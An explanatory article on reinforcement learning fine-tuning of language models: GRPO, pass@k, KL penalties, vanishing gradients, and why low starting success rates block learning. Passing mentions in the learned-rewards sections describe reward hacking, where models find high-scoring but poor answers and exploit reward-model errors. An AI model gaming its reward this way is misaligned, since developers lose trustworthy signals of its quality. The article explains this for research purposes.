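# How reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models depends on the starting model and on problem difficulty

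## What does reinforcement learning fine-tuning do to a language model?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a language model on its own output. The model samples answers to a problem, a program or a second model scores each one, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use RL fine-tuning after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and often after some further training on worked examples. The model as it is just before RL fine-tuning is called the starting model.

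In the best-known case, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model that had not been fine-tuned. They gave it mathematics, programming and logic problems, but no demonstrations of how to reason. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for following a prescribed format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

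### Supplied answers and sampled answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. It computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, one position at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) writes this as p(y|x), the probability of output y given input x. If you ask a model the same question a hundred times, some answers will come up often, some once, and most never. All fine-tuning methods change this distribution, but they differ in where the answers they train on come from.

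In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), somebody supplies the answers the model learns from. Training minimises −ln p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the supplied answer y for prompt x. This loss grows as the answer becomes less probable, from about 0.7 at a probability of one half to about 20.7 at one in a billion. The model can therefore learn from answers it would almost never have written itself.

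RL maximises the expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible answers, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. There are too many possible answers to compute this average exactly, so RL estimates it from a sample of the model's answers. An answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not be sampled, so it will have no influence on the update. RL doesn't need worked solutions, only a way to score answers, but which answers get scored depends on what the model already tends to produce.

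A method halfway between SFT and RL samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and applies SFT to them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the RL method GRPO, compared two versions of this halfway method. One drew all its samples from the initial model, and the other drew fresh samples from the model as it changed. They did about equally well early on, when the model had changed little, but the version with fresh samples did better later. RL of the kind described here always uses fresh or nearly fresh samples.

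### One GRPO step on one problem

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization, where "policy" is the RL term for the model in training. Suppose the model samples a group of eight answers to the problem 17 × 24, which equals 408.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 408 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 408 | 1 | +1.29 |
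| 391 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 4,080 | 0 | −0.77 |

A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. The mean reward for the group is 3/8, or 0.375. For k correct answers out of G, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G−k))/G, which here is √15/8, or 0.484. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the advantage is (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29 for the correct answers and (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77 for the others.

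To update the model, the procedure first computes the gradient of each answer's log-probability, which is the direction to change the model's weights to make that answer more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the answer's advantage, averages the results over the group and takes a small step in that direction. This makes the three correct answers more likely and the five wrong ones less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any one round can change an answer's probability. The updated model then generates new answers for the next round.

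Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If one of the three correct answers contains a mistake that happened to cancel out, the update reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the answer. If a wrong answer has seven good lines and one bad one, the update lowers the probability of all eight. Only averaging over many samples corrects for this. DeepSeek's run used 16 answers per question and 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

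If all eight answers had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that two popular variants differ from GRPO in how they handle the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, so the advantages in this example would be +0.625 and −0.375, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

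GRPO derives from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about the same size as the model, to predict the reward, and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO compares it with the group's mean reward instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

### Where the reward comes from

The score in the example is a verifiable reward, which a program computes from a known answer. For code, the program instead runs the model's solution against test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the usual name for training with such rewards, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

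Earlier work mostly used rewards learned from people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used PPO to raise the score that this reward model gave. This works for requests with no single right answer, such as a story about a frog, but the score only estimates people's opinions. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. A model trained for a long time against such a score can find answers that score well without being good, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning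 problems for this reason. The last RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400.

GRPO works with either learned or verifiable rewards, and the original DeepSeekMath run used a learned reward model. Verifiable rewards make it easier to study what RL does, because they give a statement like "the model solves this problem 30% of the time" an exact meaning.

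### Success rate and difficulty

That percentage is the success rate, p, which is the probability that one sampled answer to a given input is correct. It varies widely between problems in the same test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three short Python exercises that a person might consider fairly similar in difficulty. The paper's 12-billion-parameter model, Codex, solved them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

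In RL research, a "hard" problem usually means one that a particular model has a low probability p of solving. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, sampled eight answers to each of 15,470 mathematics problems from two OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-120b. They sorted the problems by whether none, some or all of a model's eight answers were correct, and 32.3% of the problems fell into different classes for the two models. Some of that difference must be luck, since a model with p = 0.9 gets all eight right only 43% of the time and could change class if sampled again. The classes also depend on the token limit, the maximum length of an answer. When Lu and colleagues raised it from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, the share of problems with no correct answer fell from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many problems had seemed hard because the model ran out of tokens.

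Training then shifts p further. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, followed 1,495 grade-school word problems through a GRPO run on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, sampling 32 answers to each problem at every checkpoint. The mean success rate rose from 0.655 to 0.798. Of the 270 problems that began in the middle band, with p between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were still there at the end. The ranking of problems from easy to hard changed much less (the rank correlation between start and finish was 0.81), so the problems mostly kept their order as they became easier. Li and colleagues also report that p reversed direction at least once for about 53% of problems, counting changes of 0.125 or more. That figure deserves less weight because, with 32 samples, two estimates of an unchanged p of 0.5 will typically differ by about 0.125 by chance. At a threshold of 0.25,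 the share drops to 5%.

A difficulty label assigned before training therefore goes out of date. *DARE* (2026) tested several methods of estimating difficulty during a GRPO run on another small Qwen model. The errors of all the existing methods began to grow after roughly 40 steps.

### Counting success over several attempts: pass@k

The success rate p is the probability that a model solves a problem in one attempt. To find out whether the model can solve the problem at all, researchers allow several attempts and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If p were known exactly, pass@k for one problem would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the Codex exercise with p = 0.005, pass@1 is 0.5% and pass@100 is about 39%. Across all 164 exercises in the test, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per exercise and 70.2% with 100.

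In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong, so the fraction is the chance that a random handful of k contains no correct answer.

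For the eight answers to 17 × 24, n = 8 and c = 3. If k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to pick four answers, and C(5, 4) = 5 of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 5/70, or 0.93. The simpler formula, with 3/8 in place of p, gives 1 − (5/8)^4, or 0.85, and it is also too low on average. With k = 6 the estimator returns exactly 1, because only five answers are wrong and any six must include a correct one. Eight samples are weak evidence for such a high estimate, which is why n should be well above k. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for k up to 100. The samples must also be independent draws from the model for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says evaluators violate this condition when they use the number of test cases in place of the number of attempts.

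Pass@k depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@k also reflects what a user would get only if a perfect checker picked out a correct answer whenever the k answers included one. For a user who sees a single reply, the relevant measure is pass@1.

### The penalty for drifting away

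Many RL recipes subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RL to language models, used this penalty to keep the model "from moving too far" from the original. The InstructGPT work used it to stop the model from over-optimising an imperfect reward model.

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, usually the starting model. It is computed by sampling answers from the model in training, dividing each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the reference, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio. The divergence grows little when the model abandons old answers and a lot when it adopts ones that the reference almost never gave. If a model with a success rate of 0.375 on a problem dropped all its wrong answers and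 kept the right ones in their old proportions, the divergence would be ln(1/0.375), about 1. If the starting success rate were one in a million, the same change would give a divergence of almost 14.

How much this matters depends on the weight of the penalty. DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, which limits how fast the model changes more than how far it changes in total. Others leave the penalty out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the argument that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) adds that omitting it gives the model more freedom to explore and saves memory. Even without the penalty, the result still depends on the starting model, because at the first step all the answers come from that model.

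### Starting model and difficulty

How much the result of RL depends on the starting model is linked to how unevenly training affects easy and hard inputs, because the starting model determines which inputs are easy or hard. Some evidence suggests the unevenness is large. Lu and colleagues sampled eight answers from gpt-oss-120b for each of about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems. For roughly 88% of the problems, the eight answers were either all correct or all wrong, and usually all correct. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that most of the improvement during training came from the easier examples.

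A paper that reports a ten-point gain from a new RL method has measured that method on one starting model and one set of problems, and the same method may do nothing on others. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) discusses an extreme case in which random rewards raised the mathematics scores of one family of models, a gain the rewards can hardly explain. A higher pass@1 may mean that the model now solves problems it could not solve before, or that it more often gives correct answers it could already produce. DeepSeekMath, for example, found that RL improved the majority vote over many samples but not pass@k. A flat score may mean only that the model never produced a correct answer for the training to reward.

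## Why does the starting model decide which inputs give a learning signal?

RL compares answers the model samples, so an input gives a learning signal only when those answers earn different rewards. If training includes a KL penalty, the starting model also limits the best result training can reach. At the penalty weights developers use, that limit leaves room for large improvement even on very hard inputs, and training is limited more by whether the model samples answers with different rewards.

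### The best reachable model is a reweighted starting model

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β is the weight of the penalty. Write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to input x, and r(x,y) for the reward of that answer. If the model could take on any distribution at all, the best one would be

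π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by maximising Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) for a single input. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot increase this quantity, so its derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer. That derivative is r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives the formula.

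Two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it, so an answer with zero probability in the starting model stays at zero.

With a 0/1 reward, the formula multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). The log-odds therefore rise by 1/β on every input, whatever its difficulty. If 1/β = 5, the odds grow by a factor of about 148.

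| Starting success rate | Success rate at the optimum, 1/β = 5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 |
| 0 | 0 |

The one-in-a-million problem improves by almost the full factor of 148 and is still practically unsolved.

The β needed to reach a given success rate also depends on the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates that reaching a success rate of 0.9 requires a β of 0.23 for a model that starts at 0.1 and 0.45 for one that starts at 0.5. An experiment that compares two starting models at the same β therefore confounds how good each model was at the start with how much the penalty limited its change.

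In practice β is usually much smaller than 0.2. The DeepSeekMath run used 0.04, which makes 1/β equal to 25. With a 0/1 reward, the optimum at that value would raise a one-in-a-million success rate above 0.9999. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A success rate would stay at zero only if it started at exactly zero. That can't happen in a language model, because the softmax function that turns its scores into token probabilities always returns positive numbers. With penalties this weak, the formula can't explain why hard problems stay unsolved, so the explanation has to come from how training reaches the optimum or why it doesn't.

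One possible failure is that the network can't represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a toy model that generates three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the model predicts each token from only the previous one. As β shrank, the success rate approached 1, but at 1/β = 5 the model had already put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences. Such a model can concentrate on a few correct answers much more easily than it can keep all of them in proportion. The paper presents this as a tendency to expect in real models but doesn't prove that it must happen.

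GRPO also departs from the formula, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed an idealised GRPO with no clipping, in which every round reaches its exact optimum. After each round, the log-odds of success exceed those of the starting model by 1/(β√(p(1−p) + ε)), where p is the success rate before the round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is about 2/β at p = 0.5 and 10/β at p = 0.01, so in theory the division helps hard problems most, although a success rate of zero stays at zero.

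Mroueh also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school word problems, and its mean success rate on the test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh tracked a few randomly chosen test problems during training and reports that success rates that started at zero hardly changed. This is weak evidence because it comes from only a few problems, and a success rate of "zero" means only that none of 50 samples was correct.

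### A group is informative only if its rewards differ

A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has zero advantages throughout and contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If each of G answers is correct with probability p, independently of the others, they are all right with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group, which contains at least one of each, is therefore

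1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is about 0.99 at p = 0.5, 0.57 at p = 0.1, 0.08 at p = 0.01 and 0.008 at p = 0.001. The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time also produces a mixed group only 8% of the time. The missing signal matters less in that case because the model has little left to learn on the problem.

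When p is very small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G × p. If p is one in a million, a trainer using groups of eight would see about one mixed group in every 125,000, or one per million answers. Larger groups don't reduce the number of answers needed, because doubling G doubles both the answers per group and the chance that the group is mixed. If DeepSeek had used all 5.3 million answers of its R1 run on a single problem, with p fixed at one in a million, it would have expected about five correct answers.

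Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with a success rate measured from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be uninformative, as would 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. As a check, they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts and found that 43% were uninformative. The 17% figure is probably a little high, because it treats the 11.2% of problems with 0 or 64 correct attempts as if the model would always fail or always succeed on them. Some of those problems would eventually produce a group with both correct and incorrect attempts.

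These shares depend on both the model and the set of problems. On Lu and colleagues' problem set, the stronger gpt-oss-120b produced uniform groups for most problems, usually because every answer was correct. Dropping uniform groups, as DAPO does, avoids wasted updates but doesn't produce a correct answer to a problem that had none.

A problem that produces an uninformative group can still produce informative ones later in training. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one can raise the success rate on another until its groups start to include both correct and incorrect answers. This is one reason two problems with the same starting p can end training with different success rates.

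A mixed group, which has both correct and incorrect answers, can still miss a rare kind of correct answer. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how often this happens. If a model solves a problem half the time, and 1% of all its answers use an unusual but valid method, the formula gives the chance of a mixed group without that method as 0.49 with two samples, 0.92 with eight and 0.28 with 128. Very small groups are often uniform and change nothing, while very large ones usually include the rare method. At common group sizes, most updates reinforce the usual method and include no examples of the unusual one.

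Plyusov and colleagues show that a rare correct method can lose probability when it isn't sampled, even as the total probability of a correct answer grows. Probabilities sum to 1, so the sampled answers gain at the expense of the rest. In their simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but intermediate group sizes concentrated it on the fewest correct answers.

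### Small differences in reward give small gradients

So far the obstacle has been that a sample may contain no correct answer. Suppose that a trainer could get around this by averaging over every possible answer instead of sampling a few. Training would still be slow on an input whose likely answers all earn about the same reward. Razin and colleagues proved this in their 2023 paper on vanishing gradients. For rewards between −1 and 1,

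‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3).

Here V(x) is the expected reward on input x, and ∇V(x) is its gradient, the direction and rate of its steepest increase as the model's weights change. STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the answers the model would sample. L is the length of an answer in tokens, and γ is the maximum rate at which the model's token scores can change as its weights change. When all likely answers earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero whether that reward is 0.2 or a perfect 1, because the bound depends on the reward's standard deviation and not on its mean.

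In the proof, an answer is exceptional if its reward is more than a threshold c away from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, exceptional answers have a total probability of at most STD²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγ · STD²/c² to the gradient. The other answers have rewards within c of the mean, so shifting probability among them changes the expected reward little, and they contribute at most 2Lγ · c. A larger c makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting c = STD^(2/3) makes both terms multiples of STD^(2/3), and their sum is the bound, 6Lγ · STD^(2/3).

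With a 0/1 reward, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the factor STD^(2/3) falls from 0.63 at p = 0.5 to 0.10 at p = 0.001. The true gradient falls faster. It equals p(1−p) times the difference between the average direction that favours right answers and the average direction that favours wrong ones. If that difference stays the same size, the gradient is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5. The theorem is useful because it also covers rewards with more than two levels.

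SFT avoids the problem because it does not scale the supplied answer's log-probability gradient by the answer's probability. The expected RL gradient multiplies each answer's log-probability gradient by both the answer's probability and its reward.

Using PPO or the Adam optimiser doesn't remove the difficulty. Razin and colleagues show that PPO's objective has the same gradient as the expected reward at the start of each round, so the bound applies to PPO too. Adam, which nearly everyone uses, rescales the gradient of a whole batch rather than of each input, so inputs with tiny gradients still contribute little compared with the others.

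### How slow is slow?

An upper bound on the gradient at one moment doesn't show how long training will take, so Razin and colleagues compared RL and SFT in a simplified case where they could bound the training time. There, the time RL needs to classify an input correctly grows at least as fast as 1/STD², while the time SFT needs grows no faster than ln(1/STD).

The analysis assumes a linear classifier with a fixed set of labels, a reward of 1 for the correct label and −1 for any other, and a vanishingly small learning rate. The inputs are orthonormal, so training on one has no effect on the others. The classifier starts out wrong on the input in question and gives all the wrong labels equal probability. Both methods use exact gradients.

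With these rewards, STD is 2√(p(1−p)). When p falls from 0.001 to one in a million, 1/STD² rises from about 250 to about 250,000, while ln(1/STD) rises from about 2.8 to about 6.2. Ignoring constants, the lower bound for RL therefore grows a thousandfold, and the upper bound for SFT slightly more than doubles. In RL, the log-odds of a rare correct label grow at a rate roughly proportional to p, so progress is slow until p has risen.

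Language models break these assumptions, most obviously because training on one input affects performance on others. Improvement on easier problems can raise p on a hard one, which the theorem doesn't cover. I expect some form of the contrast between RL and SFT to hold for language models, since it comes from the factor of p in the RL gradient, but the exact rates apply only to the linear model.

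### Evidence from small models

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, which are both tiny by current standards. They sampled ten outputs per input to estimate the standard deviation of each input's reward, then fine-tuned the models with PPO or SFT.

In three of the seven datasets, the starting model's outputs for many inputs earned rewards that were low on average and nearly the same. The problem was worst in NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, and ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table. The model often just continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its outputs scored about equally badly.

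If low reward variation limits RL, inputs whose rewards vary more at the start should change more during RL. The correlation between an input's starting reward standard deviation and the change in its mean reward was 0.48 on NarrativeQA and 0.46 on ToTTo for RL, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 for SFT. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, it was 0.72 for both methods, because most low-variation inputs there already had high rewards and little room to change. RL also did worse relative to SFT on datasets where low-variation inputs were more common.

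These correlations may also arise because RL never sampled the good outputs. To test this, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact expected gradient, so every update took the correct label into account. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. RL failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time, while SFT learned them quickly, so poor exploration can't be the only cause. The result held for three small networks, two of them image classifiers, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a modern language model. In the text-generation experiments, a short phase of SFT before RL reduced the problem.

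Choshen, Fox and colleagues had earlier found a similar limit in machine translation, in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). They simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from a real translation model's probabilities and giving the correct token the highest reward. RL made that token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, when the correct token was not the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

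Choshen and colleagues suspected that much of the benefit attributed to RL came from the model simply becoming more confident in the tokens it already ranked highest. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes this with experiments in which translation quality improved without a matching rise in confidence. These results leave open how long RL would take to promote a token that the starting model ranks very low.

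### How GRPO and Dr. GRPO weight difficulty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly offsets the shrinking gradient. In a group with k correct answers out of G, the rewards have standard deviation σ = √(k(G−k))/G. Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update equals σ times the difference between the average log-probability gradient of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. Each correct answer has an advantage of (G−k)/(Gσ) and each wrong one has −k/(Gσ), so averaging over the group gives this difference a coefficient of k(G−k)/(G²σ), which simplifies to σ. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its coefficient is σ².

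With very large groups, GRPO therefore weights a problem by √(p(1−p)), and Dr. GRPO weights it by p(1−p). The table gives these weights relative to a problem with p = 0.5, assuming the contrast is the same size for every problem. The column for groups of eight uses Bay and Yearick's exact formula, which averages σ over the possible values of k.

| Success rate p | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 8 | Dr. GRPO |
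|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.0057 | 0.0040 |

At a success rate of p = 0.001, GRPO with very large groups gives a problem about 16 times the relative weight that Dr. GRPO does. With groups of eight, the factor falls to about 1.4, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can only enlarge updates from groups that contain both successes and failures. At this success rate, more than 99% of groups of eight have identical rewards.

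Bay and Yearick's calculation for Big-Math shows the same gap between theory and practice. They count a problem as extreme if its success rate is below 0.1 or above 0.9. With very large groups, extreme problems would account for 13.9% of the total weight under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. In a simulated run with groups of eight, they accounted for 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO. Extreme problems include very easy ones, so the extra weight under GRPO doesn't all go to problems that the model needs to learn.

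In the same simulation, GRPO raised the mean success rate on the hardest quarter of problems to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Each of the 6,000 simulated problems had its own single adjustable parameter, so training on one problem did not affect the others. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but a language model shares its weights across problems and could behave differently.

### Learned rewards can be accurate and still teach slowly

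With a 0/1 reward, the success rate determines the standard deviation of the reward. A learned reward model gives graded scores, so their standard deviation can be small even when the model ranks the answers perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward model's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, with its reward variance, the square of the standard deviation.

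The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least as fast as the average reward variance to the power −1/3. This bound doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. A reward model that scores a starting model's likely answers 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 may rank them perfectly, but the differences are so small that they provide very little signal for training.

To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models whose scores they had put on a common scale. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, to represent people's true preferences. The five ordinary reward models had score variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the starting model's own answer pairs correctly. The researchers also built a perfectly accurate reward model, which ranked every pair as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were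 closer together, with a variance of 0.111. Training with this model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

After one pass through the data, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the gain in the true reward, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to separate accuracy from variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful. In longer runs with the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the model learned to exploit their errors.

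The theorem concerns the plain expected reward, and the Pythia experiments used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would cancel out a uniform shrinking of the differences between scores but could not help where the sampled answers all receive the same score.

Reward variance also depends on which answers the starting model tends to produce. If a reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else, a starting model that sometimes writes that answer can learn from the scores, but one that almost never does will almost always get the same score. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting model, even when the starting models have the same expected true reward. They also trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 models with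 four publicly available reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between starting models. The reward model with the highest variance gave the largest gains in its own score for every starting model, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward.

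## What happens when experimenters change only the starting model?

If RL can reinforce only the answers a model samples, then making an answer more or less likely before training should change whether RL can teach it. Several groups have tested this by altering the starting model and keeping the RL procedure the same. Comparing two released models is a poor test because they differ in many ways at once.

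### Making one answer more or less likely

Clay and colleagues ran the most direct test, using four Qwen models and one target sentence, a film quotation beginning "life is like a box of chocolates". They fine-tuned one copy of each model on a mixture of 20% target sentence and 80% other film quotations, which made the target more likely. They trained another copy in the opposite direction to make the target less likely. Then they applied the same RL to both copies and to the unmodified model. The reward was sparse, with an answer scoring zero unless it contained the whole target sentence. Extra text lowered the score.

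The table shows the probability of the target sentence before and after RL, estimated from 10,000 samples.

| Model | Target made more likely | Unmodified | Target made less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

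The largest model, the unmodified Qwen3-8B, learned nothing, while the smallest model reached 92.5% after SFT made the sentence more likely. The Qwen3-8B result also answers the objection that training against the sentence might have damaged the models in the last column, because the unmodified Qwen3-8B failed without any such training. An estimate of 0% here means the true probability is below roughly 0.03%.

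Clay and colleagues write that the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B "failed entirely", but its probability rose about twentyfold. That looks more like slow progress, and a longer run might have gone further. The reward for Qwen2-7B, which had a better start, stayed flat for about 40 steps before climbing.

The KL penalty doesn't explain these differences. If training had reached the optimum under the penalty, RL would have multiplied the odds of the sentence by about the same factor in every copy of a given model. For Qwen3-1.7B, RL actually multiplied the odds by about 460 in the copy with the boosted sentence and by 23 in the unmodified model. The unmodified model was still far from its optimum when training stopped.

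The researchers repeated the test on one problem from the 2025 AIME, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 128 samples per estimate. When SFT had already raised the success rate to 26.6%, RL took it to 85.9%. Without SFT it went from 3.92% to 10.2%, which is about 5 correct answers in 128 before RL and 13 after. The copy trained against the correct answer stayed at zero. (A dense reward took the unmodified model to 92.2%, so the sparse reward was part of the obstacle.)

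The starting success rate doesn't fully determine the outcome. Qwen2-7B started at 3.52% on the sentence task and almost reached 100%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started slightly higher on the AIME problem and stalled near 10%. One likely reason is that all successes on the sentence task contain the same words, so each one reinforces the others. Correct solutions to a math problem can differ, and some reach the right answer through faulty steps.

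In ordinary RL, progress on easier problems can help a model solve a harder one, but these narrow tests involve only a single sentence, so there are no easier problems to learn from. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a low starting probability can block learning, but it probably overstates how often this happens in practice.

The same pattern appears in a more practical task. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using RL to train Llama 3.1 8B to write formal models of business processes. Without SFT on the task, syntactic quality settled at 0.664, below even the worst run that began with SFT. According to the paper, the sampled answers were all so poor that ranking them against each other gave only noise. Pragmatic quality, which rewards simplicity, still reached 0.885, so skipping SFT mainly hurt the model's ability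 to follow the format's strict rules.

### Pretraining data and the style of answer that wins

Most RL experiments begin with models whose pretraining data is secret. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) instead pretrained models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included sets of worked problems in formats that a program can recognise. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are in ordinary language. The researchers then ran PPO on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with a 0/1 reward.

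RL made the models converge on one format. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three formats switched to writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style code during the first pass through the RL problems, when accuracy also rose fastest.

RL usually converged on the format that was most accurate at the start, even if another format was more common. In one model, 62% of answers before RL were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% were in the TinyGSM format, but RL converged on TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The starting shares were similar to those in the first model, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but this time RL converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy fell. Starting frequency and accuracy were therefore not enough to predict which format RL would converge on.

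Model size also affected which format the model converged on. The 1-billion-parameter model that had seen all three formats converged on ordinary language, although this was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at answering correctly in ordinary language. That would make sense if the format a model converges on depends on how fast its accuracy in each format improves during RL, but they didn't test this separately.

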